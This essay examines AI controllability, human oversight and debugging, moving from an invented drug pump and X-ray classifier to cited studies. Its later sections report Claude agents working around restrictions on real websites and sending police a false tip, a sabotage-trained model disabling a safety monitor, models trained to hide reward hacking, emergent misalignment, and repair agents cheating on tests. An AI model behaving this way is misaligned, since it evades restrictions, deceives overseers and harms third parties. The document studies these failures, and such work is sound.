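| She works out that the sensor has slipped | 35 | 90 |
| She takes over and sets a lower dose | 20 | 110 |
| The lower dose takes effect | 15 | 125 |

By the time she understands the problem, the 90 seconds are over. Intervention works only if

noticing + understanding + taking over + taking effect < time until harm

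and here the left side is 125 seconds.

A better explanation would help but would not be enough by itself. If the screen showed the sensor's signal going flat, the nurse might understand the fault in 10 seconds instead of 35, which would cut the total to 100 seconds. A button that restores the last steady dose would cut the takeover from 20 seconds to 5, for a total of 110 seconds without the better screen. Both changes together would cut the total to 85 seconds, 5 seconds before the patient would be harmed.

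The hospital could also give the job to a separate program that freezes the dose within a second or so whenever the reading changes faster than a real patient's pressure could. ISO/IEC's definition allows this, since a controller need not be human, but someone then has to make sure the program itself is sound.

According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC specification, a transfer of control should ideally happen within reasonable limits of time and complexity. But the two requirements contain no deadline, so a manufacturer could truthfully call the original pump controllable.

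### Control in other standards and in philosophy

"Controllability" has other meanings in neighbouring fields, and the pump would be assessed differently under each. ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on the quality of AI systems, treats "user controllability" as part of usability. According to ISO/IEC, that standard emphasises the interface through which a person controls a system, whereas TS 8200 is more about the functions that make control possible. A pump with a working override hidden four menus deep has the function but a poor interface. A pump could also have a large red stop button that looks easy to use but isn't connected to anything.

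In ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time. Engineers grade each hazardous event by how many drivers could manage this: at least 99% in class C1, at least 90% in class C2, and fewer than 90% in class C3. They combine this grade with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to decide how strictly they must develop the part. The original pump would do badly by this measure, because an ordinary nurse arrives in time and still fails to prevent the harm. This is the most useful of the engineering meanings for judging safety, since it depends on whether people prevent the harm. But it requires evidence about how real people react, which is expensive to collect and scarce for new kinds of system.

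Philosophers have asked what would make human control meaningful, particularly over weapons that select their own targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. "Tracing" requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system directly. A hospital pump running unattended could be under meaningful human control if it reliably did what doctors have good reason to want, and if a named physician understood its limits and answered for its use.

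The account also explains what is wrong with some arrangements that look like control. A nurse who has to press "confirm" 200 times a shift, without time to check the doses or training in how the system fails, has a control point. But if a patient dies, it would be unfair to trace the death to her. Tracking and tracing are much harder to test than a button, though, because someone has to decide whose reasons count and how much understanding is enough.

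### How much explanation does control need?

ISO/IEC says that controllability can be important for AI systems whose techniques "cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviours". On this view, control can take the place of explanation, because people who can't understand a machine can still switch it off. But the literature on explainable AI presents explanations as helping to make systems controllable. Both views can be right, because some interventions require much less understanding than others.

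Using an emergency stop requires little knowledge of the machine. Someone who sees a child's scarf caught in an escalator can hit the button without knowing anything about the motor. Similarly, if the nurse skipped the 35 seconds of diagnosis and took 5 seconds to press the pump's stop button, the overdose would end after 75 seconds, in time to prevent the stroke.

However, stopping works this well only when a stopped system is safe. A luggage belt can safely stand still for an hour, though this causes some missed flights. If the patient's pressure really is falling, stopping the drug could kill her, so the nurse does need to know whether the sensor is right. The more dangerous it is to stop a system, the more its controller has to understand before acting. Designers can reduce this need by giving the system a safe condition to fall back on, such as a moderate fixed dose that most patients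 would tolerate for a few minutes.

Requiring a system to show its state is also, in a broad sense, a requirement for explainability. The nurse must be able to see the dose, the reported pressure and whether the pump is in automatic mode, but she can't learn from these why the network set that dose. Controllability therefore nearly always requires some information about what a system is doing, but often no explanation of why.

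The reasons for an AI system's outputs become important when an overseer has to decide which outputs to overrule. Suppose a system gives correct advice in 90 of every 100 cases. Its overseer corrects 8 of the 10 mistakes, but she also replaces 10 of the 90 correct answers with wrong ones. Together they get 88 cases right, two fewer than the system would have got alone. She could avoid overruling correct answers by accepting everything, but then she would correct no mistakes. An explanation improves the result only if it helps her tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

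### Explanations and wrong advice

Early studies suggested that explanations do this, since people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that these improvements had appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than either the person or the team. There, an explanation can improve decisions just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often. They therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants on three sets of tasks, two that involved judging whether a review was positive or negative and one that used questions from a law school admission test.

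Participants and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations didn't add to the gain. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. An overseer who reacts to explanations this way has less effective control than one who sees only the answer, because she is less likely to veto a wrong recommendation.

The wider literature supports this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to this gap. Pairs tended to outperform both members when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was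 better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. If they are right, overseers will become less able to correct AI systems case by case, because the systems have been quickly overtaking people at more tasks.

Many of these experiments used members of the public on short tasks with little at stake, but biased AI predictions also misled professionals. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases with chest X-rays. Without help, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Some of the AI predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and these lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Other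 clinicians also saw a picture of the areas that had influenced the model, which could have alerted them that it was relying on irrelevant ones. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

This is stronger evidence than the review-reading tasks provide, because the participants were qualified and the explanations contained a real clue to the fault. But they were answering an online survey, whereas a doctor treating a patient has other evidence and more reason to be careful.

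Later experiments with language models found a similar pattern. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Participants relied more on the model's answer when it came with supporting details, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check.

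Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI and had learned that such systems make mistakes. One group received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and scored about 14 points lower than the group whose advice didn't contain those errors. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study was small.

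The results look less discouraging when checking an answer is easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI system. On hard mazes, explanations that made the answer easy to check reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps a person overrule an AI system only to the extent that it lets her verify the recommendation. A path drawn through a maze does this because she can trace it to the exit. A highlighted region on an X-ray shows which part of the image the model relied on, but she still has to read the X-ray herself.

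The flat signal on the pump's screen would be a useful explanation, because the nurse can look at the sensor and see that it has slipped. A statement that "low blood pressure" was the main factor in raising the dose would be accurate, but it would probably reassure her when she should be checking the sensor.

Designers can also make people think before they see the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, such as asking them to decide first or making them wait. These methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a problem for deployers who mainly worry that staff will refuse to use the system.

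### The case against relying on overseers

Governments nonetheless often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring human supervision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and finds two main faults. People can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. By assuming that people can, the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. The same objection applies to the AI Act's duty of human oversight if a deployer treats the duty as met once it has appointed someone.

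Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before using it. The public could then review the plan and reject it. For the pump, the hospital would have to test whether its nurses catch a slipped sensor in time. Writing "a nurse supervises the pump" in its safety documents would not be enough.

Some evidence suggests that overseers can do better than Green's argument implies. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a US child welfare hotline whose staff used a computer-generated risk score to decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had information of their own, including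 what the caller had told them and the family's records, whereas the clinicians and maze-solvers in the experiments mostly had only the case in front of them. An overseer's independent information may therefore matter more than the machine's explanation, although one hotline is not enough to establish this.

Other researchers accept much of the criticism and try to specify what effective oversight would require. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit her role. The first two resemble the requirements in ISO/IEC TS 8200. The other two concern the overseer herself, and TS 8200 largely assumes they are met. A nurse who is exhausted, or whose manager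 penalises delays, may fail to intervene even with a perfect display and a working button.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Suggested safeguards include fixed terms of office and collective decisions. These suit an authority that reviews benefit claims better than an intensive care ward, where staff may have only 90 seconds to decide, too little time to convene a committee.

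Green's demand for evidence is compatible with both replies and seems the right default. The experiments show that the success of human oversight varies so much with the task, the overseer and the information she has that nobody should assume it without testing. They don't show that oversight always fails.

### Agents that act before anyone looks

In the examples so far, a person stands near the machine. AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, often run with nobody watching. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that in some of these runs, the company's Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, including sites run by US government agencies. For instance, they bypassed restrictions and submitted forms that they should have left alone. Anthropic considers the real-world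 impact minimal.

An Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The tip arrived on 18 July and doesn't seem to have diverted police resources, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic didn't discover it for more than two months. The company notified the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the tip arrived.

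Anthropic did have a record of what its models had done, so the systems' state was visible in that sense. In July the company began reviewing transcripts, the logs of each run, and found most of the cases that way. But when nobody reads a transcript until weeks after an action, people can investigate the action but not prevent it. In terms of the inequality above, noticing took more than two months, while the hazard developed in the time it takes to send a form.

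It is harder to say how well the models obeyed instructions. Park (2026), in a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, explains that most cases involved what the company calls persistence, in which a model that couldn't finish a task within its limits worked around them instead of stopping. These cases are not evidence that the models would have ignored a person who told them to stop, because in the cases Anthropic describes nobody intervened at the time. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the systems were therefore in an unsafe state, but nothing suggests that they were out of control. Still, a restriction is an instruction given in advance. When people can't watch every step, they control a model mainly through such instructions, so a model that works around them is less controllable, even if it would stop when told to.

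According to Park, Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about what the models were allowed to do might have prevented some of the failures, but also that people give agents vague tasks every day. For example, a user who asks her agent to "sort out the refund" will rarely list the websites it must not use.

It is also unclear how often this happens. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it had reviewed or what share of runs was affected. People outside Anthropic can therefore learn from the company's report that such behaviour occurs, but they can't estimate the risk from it.

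The number of transcripts makes human review impractical. After more serious incidents, in which models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending five minutes on each of these would need more than 400 years of full-time work. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts, and with them a January incident that the company found only in August.

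So an AI system is already doing much of the observing. ISO/IEC's definition allows for this, as it does for the program that freezes the pump. But a reviewer from the same family of models may share the weaknesses of the model under review, so people need to check a sample of its judgements, including transcripts that it passed as harmless. Searching transcripts is also much less useful if models conceal evidence of what they have done. Anthropic found that the models in the security incidents never tried to do this, so the record of those incidents seems to be reliable.

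Anthropic responded in October by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its new monitoring tools worked reliably. Like an emergency stop, this could work at once, without anyone needing to know why the models behaved as they did. It also shows that control can limit research, since, as Park explains, researchers can't realistically imitate a live web search without web access. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic, the new tools blocked every case in the report. That is a good sign, but the company already knew about these cases when it tested the tools.

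### Who should hold control

ISO/IEC's specification defines the controller as an *authorised* agent, but doesn't specify who or what that agent is, or who authorises it. A hospital can use a staff rota to settle who controls a pump. The developer of a general-purpose model has a kind of control that no customer can match, because it decides in training what the model will do and refuse to do, and can change this in the next version. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows how differently a developer and a deployer can see that power.

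Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to require "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

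Anthropic challenged the decision, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a national security risk of the kind the law covers. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

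The government's worry makes sense in ISO/IEC's terms. A supplier that can change how a system behaves holds a control point, and a military that relies on the system has to consider what happens if the supplier uses that control during a conflict. A deployer could reasonably have this worry about any supplier, however good its intentions. In its 13 October petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that this reasoning would justify too much. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

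Anthropic's argument has force because nearly every developer of a modern AI system can influence that system. If that ability alone justified exclusion, the government could exclude almost any supplier it disagreed with. But the ruling concerns what a US procurement law allows, so it doesn't settle who should have control. As of 20 November, the petition was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

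Each side's position would leave one party with control that nobody else can check. If the developer's restrictions prevail, a private company decides which lawful military uses are acceptable. If the deployer can demand any lawful use, people under surveillance depend entirely on the law and the department's restraint, and have no more say than the passenger at the airport. Removing the developer's influence also has a practical drawback, because the access that would let a company change a model against its customer's wishes is the same access it uses to correct a dangerous fault.

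In ordinary cases, hospitals and airports can share the power to change a system with its developer. The developer proposes each update, the deployer tests it and decides when to install it, and neither can change the running system alone. This works for a pump whose software changes twice a year. It is harder with a large model that the developer runs on its own computers and updates often, because the deployer may have no way to keep the old version and little time to find out what the new one does differently.

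## Debuggability and the repair of faults

A nurse who stops a faulty pump protects her patient, but the fault will still be there when someone switches the pump on again. Debuggability is the degree to which people can get rid of such a fault for good. Debugging takes four steps:

1. Reproduce the fault, so that people can study it whenever they like.
2. Trace it to a cause.
3. Repair the cause.
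4. Show that the repair worked and broke nothing else.

Suppose a hospital's dose calculator, an ordinary program, gives children too much of a drug. A programmer enters one child's details, gets the same wrong dose, and traces the calculation to a line that treats a weight in pounds as kilograms. She corrects the line and reruns the tests. Since the other lines are unchanged, she can work out what else her correction might affect.

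A trained network can give wrong answers even when its code is perfect. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) compares debugging models with debugging software and names the architecture, data processing and training process as places to look for a cause. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort faults by source. The training data may contain wrong labels or misleading patterns, an error may have damaged the model's parameters, or the inputs may differ from those the model learned from. The training objective can also be at fault, even when the data are flawless.

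Repairs are also less predictable. Retraining can change millions of parameters, so an attempt to fix one behaviour may unintentionally alter others. The developer of a network therefore has far more to check at the fourth step than the programmer who corrected one line.

Debuggability is different from verification and from robustness, which is how well a system keeps working when its inputs change. Verification and robustness tests can reveal a fault without identifying its cause. A highly debuggable system can still be unsafe if it has many faults that its developer could easily fix but hasn't.

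### An X-ray classifier that learned a hospital's mark

An invented example shows what each step involves for a trained network. A company trains a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Most of its pneumonia images come from one large hospital, whose machines print a small letter in the corner of the image. The company tests the network on 1,000 images of patients with pneumonia and 1,000 images of patients without it. The letter appears on 900 of the pneumonia images and 100 of the others.

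| Test images | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, with mark | 900 | 882 (98%) |
| Pneumonia, no mark | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| No pneumonia, with mark | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| No pneumonia, no mark | 900 | 864 (96%) |

The company doesn't break the results down like this, so it sees only the total of 1,856 correct answers out of 2,000, or 92.8%, which meets its specification of 90%. It then sells the network to a second hospital, whose machines print no mark. There the network misses 400 of every 1,000 pneumonia cases, and its accuracy on equal numbers of patients with and without the disease is 78%.

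Doctors at the second hospital notice that patients whom the network cleared are coming back with pneumonia. The company asks for their images, runs them through the network and reproduces the misses. It still doesn't know the cause. The second hospital's patients might be older, for instance, or its machines might produce paler images.

**Trace.** An engineer makes heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. On images from the first hospital, the maps highlight the corner. To test whether the mark there affects the output, she changes only the mark. When she erases it from the 900 marked pneumonia images, the network detects pneumonia in 540 of them instead of 882. When she pastes it onto the 900 unmarked images of patients without pneumonia, false alarms rise from 36 to 450.

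**Repair.** The company covers the corner of every training image and retrains the network.

**Show that it worked.** The new network detects 88% of pneumonia cases and clears 92% of the other patients, with or without the mark.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original test images | 92.8% | 90% |
| Accuracy on images with no mark | 78% | 90% |
| Pneumonia detected, no mark | 60% | 88% |
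| False alarms, no mark | 4% | 8% |

Accuracy on the original test has fallen because the network can no longer rely on the mark. A company that judged the repair by that figure alone would reject it. A real drawback is that false alarms at the second hospital have doubled. Per 1,000 patients in each group, the new network finds 280 more cases of pneumonia and raises 40 more false alarms, a trade-off most doctors would accept.

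Even then, if images from the first hospital also have a characteristic contrast, the network may have learned to recognise the hospital by that instead. Testing the network at a third hospital, which supplied no training images, would help the company find out.

### Can explanations reveal a fault nobody suspects?

Image classifiers have sometimes relied on irrelevant details in their training pictures. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, then used LIME, which imitates a complex model around a single case, to show that the classifier identified wolves by the snow. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues described a classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's label in the corner of the pictures. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts,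 such as text printed on the image, and did worse at hospitals that had not supplied their training data.

These cases made explanations look like a good debugging tool, and *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) describes debugging as a way developers in particular can use them. But successes alone can't show how often explanations fail, so researchers have to plant faults in models and see whether the explanations reveal them.

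In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified pictures of sky or bamboo alone with 97% accuracy. Heat maps from all the methods tested correctly put much of the emphasis on the background. The methods did worse at revealing wrong labels. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training pictures, the heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a model that had learned the correct label.

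They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The model that relied on backgrounds got a median rating of 2 with two of the three types of heat map and 3 with the third, and some participants still recommended it. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but the heat maps contributed little to this, mostly because participants could see that the model's answers were wrong.

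The participants saw pictures that contained the misleading background, but an engineer who doesn't suspect a hospital's mark may never look at an image that has one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty.

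To confirm that a model had learned the false clue, they took images without the clue that the model had assigned to other classes, added the clue, and measured the share that switched to the class associated with it. They called a model faulty if the share was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1. The invented pneumonia network labels 904 unmarked test images "no pneumonia", and adding the mark would switch about 452 of them. That share is 0.5, so the network would count as neither faulty nor normal, even though it misses 40% of pneumonia cases at the second hospital.

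The researchers tested three methods: heat maps, a method that measures the influence of a concept the user names in advance, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a result. Heat maps and the concept method could detect a visible clue when the researchers knew what to look for, but both struggled with the blur. When the researchers examined only images without the clue, none of the methods reliably showed that anything was wrong. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that didn't use it, so an engineer could spend weeks trying to repair a fault that doesn't exist.

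Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, then rated models for release. Those who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a median of 4 out of 5. The median fell to 3 with any of the explanations, and to 2 only among people who used the concept method and had been warned about possible false clues. Explanations made people more doubtful, but without a warning they weren't doubtful enough to stop the release.

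The result for unknown clues is not absolute. For three of the four heat-map methods, maps from faulty and normal models were only weakly similar, even on images without the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures such differences and concludes that some post hoc methods may be able to detect unknown false clues. However, an engineer with one model has no normal version to compare it with, and if she had one, she would release that version instead.

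### The search for a hidden objective

Language models can have more kinds of faults than image classifiers, and a model may deny a fault when asked about it. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find one anyway. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training in place of human raters, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective.

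In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate or for answers that end by recommending a film. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these flaws, and it also exploited others left out of this training. This suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

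In the original experiment, investigators sometimes got the model to reveal information about the flaws with two simple methods. Making it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person worked in 11.4% of samples, and making it write the user's next message instead of its own worked in 1.2%. Both methods failed almost completely in the replication.

The researchers therefore looked inside the replicated model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They found a feature that became active when the model recommended a film, added pointless decimals or exploited other flaws. These habits look unrelated, so the feature is a clue to a shared cause. But it also responds to chemistry and technology, and an investigator who didn't know the answer could easily have overlooked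 it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they can't tell whether the feature would have helped an auditing team. They didn't try to remove the objective, so the replication provides no evidence about repair.

One model is too few to show which methods work best. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needed no access to the investigated model's internal workings, used another model to write many varied openings for it to continue, and raised the success rate to 58%.

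Tools that use a model's internal workings helped mainly with the easier models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one set of runs, the agent detected a model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it. With the text-continuation tool, however, it succeeded in 15 of 16. On the models hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

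The agent sometimes had the right evidence but couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming competitions, and the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have done better, since the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But they had planted each behaviour with brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually.

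Automated audits have done well when the fault is conspicuous. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations at once found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a person working with an auditing agent had identified three models trained for sabotage without wrongly flagging two harmless ones. But the sabotage was blatant. One model, told to repair a safety monitor, disabled its detection functions instead.

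The best argument for examining a model's internal activity is that it can reveal faults that leave no trace in the conversation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that puts this activity into ordinary words. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used it to find cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about how someone would grade its answer, though neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. The tool can produce descriptions that the model's activity doesn't support. The paper includes a method for reducing such errors, but an auditor should still treat the descriptions as leads and check them by experiment, as the engineer did when she erased the hospital's mark.

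### Tracing and reversing misalignment

OpenAI researchers have followed one fault in language models through all four steps. The fault arises in fine-tuning, when a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples are code with security holes, the model may start giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o with insecure code, and also with bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

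To trace the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activity before and after fine-tuning. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active and tested them by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the faulty models. This is much better evidence of a cause than a heat map, because the researchers changed the suspected part and saw the behaviour change in both directions.

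Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Bad examples strengthen the characters who would write such things, and those characters also behave badly in other ways. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models and searched a million web documents for their origin. The closest matches included stories about villains and domination. Steering with a single feature returned misaligned models almost to their normal rate of misbehaviour.

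Simpler methods would have found part of this. Ordinary questions were enough to reveal that the models were misaligned, and some models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues also repaired the faulty model without using the internal features. They fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

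On a broader set of tests, the repair made every kind of misbehaviour less common, but some kinds stayed above their original level. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health examples seem to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects without undoing the original fault.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such repairs more severely in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the bad training examples, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%. The repair had removed most of the problem, but at that rate a model that answers millions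 of questions a day would still give many misaligned answers.

Diluting the bad data mostly hid the fault instead of fixing it. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions but 22.3% of the time with the Python format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

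These results are a good reason to find the cause of a fault even when a repair doesn't require it. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing trips because they knew the bad recipes contained fish. Without that knowledge, a developer would have to guess which of many possible prompts might bring the fault back. Similarly, the X-ray company can test its new network on images with and without the mark only because its engineer identified the mark.

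### Repair by trial and error

AI agents can now do much of the repair work when a fault already has good tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour, checked its score on three to five tests, and tried again. The agents didn't have to explain why a fault occurred.

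The study is unusually thorough at the fourth step. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. They hid one test for each fault from the agents, and for all ten faults the top method beat the original model on the hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations with a hostile user. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

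The agents also outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven faults for which the humans had made proposals. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could refine their methods while the humans had a single attempt, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and see the agents mainly as a source of methods for people to refine.

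Some agents tried to improve the score without repairing the model. A monitor examined 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. An agent might cheat by building training data that imitated a test, or by concealing that it had broken a rule. Human engineers are also tempted to fix the test result instead of the product, but they produce fewer attempts to check.

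Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* states two further limits. The repairs may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and the study didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The second limit matters because developers keep training their models, and each round of training could undo an earlier repair.

### A fault in a released product

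Researchers planted most of the faults described so far. An unintended fault appeared in ChatGPT, which began to mention goblins and other creatures far too often. The fault was harmless, and OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of its cause and repair.

The cause was a training reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious but it points to a deeper problem in AI training*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The average "Nerdy" response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average other response, which was a strong clue to the source of the fault.

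But the habit had spread beyond the personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a style that a reward has reinforced, especially if the developer reuses the model's outputs as training data. The fault was now in the data as well as the reward, so correcting the reward alone would not have removed it.

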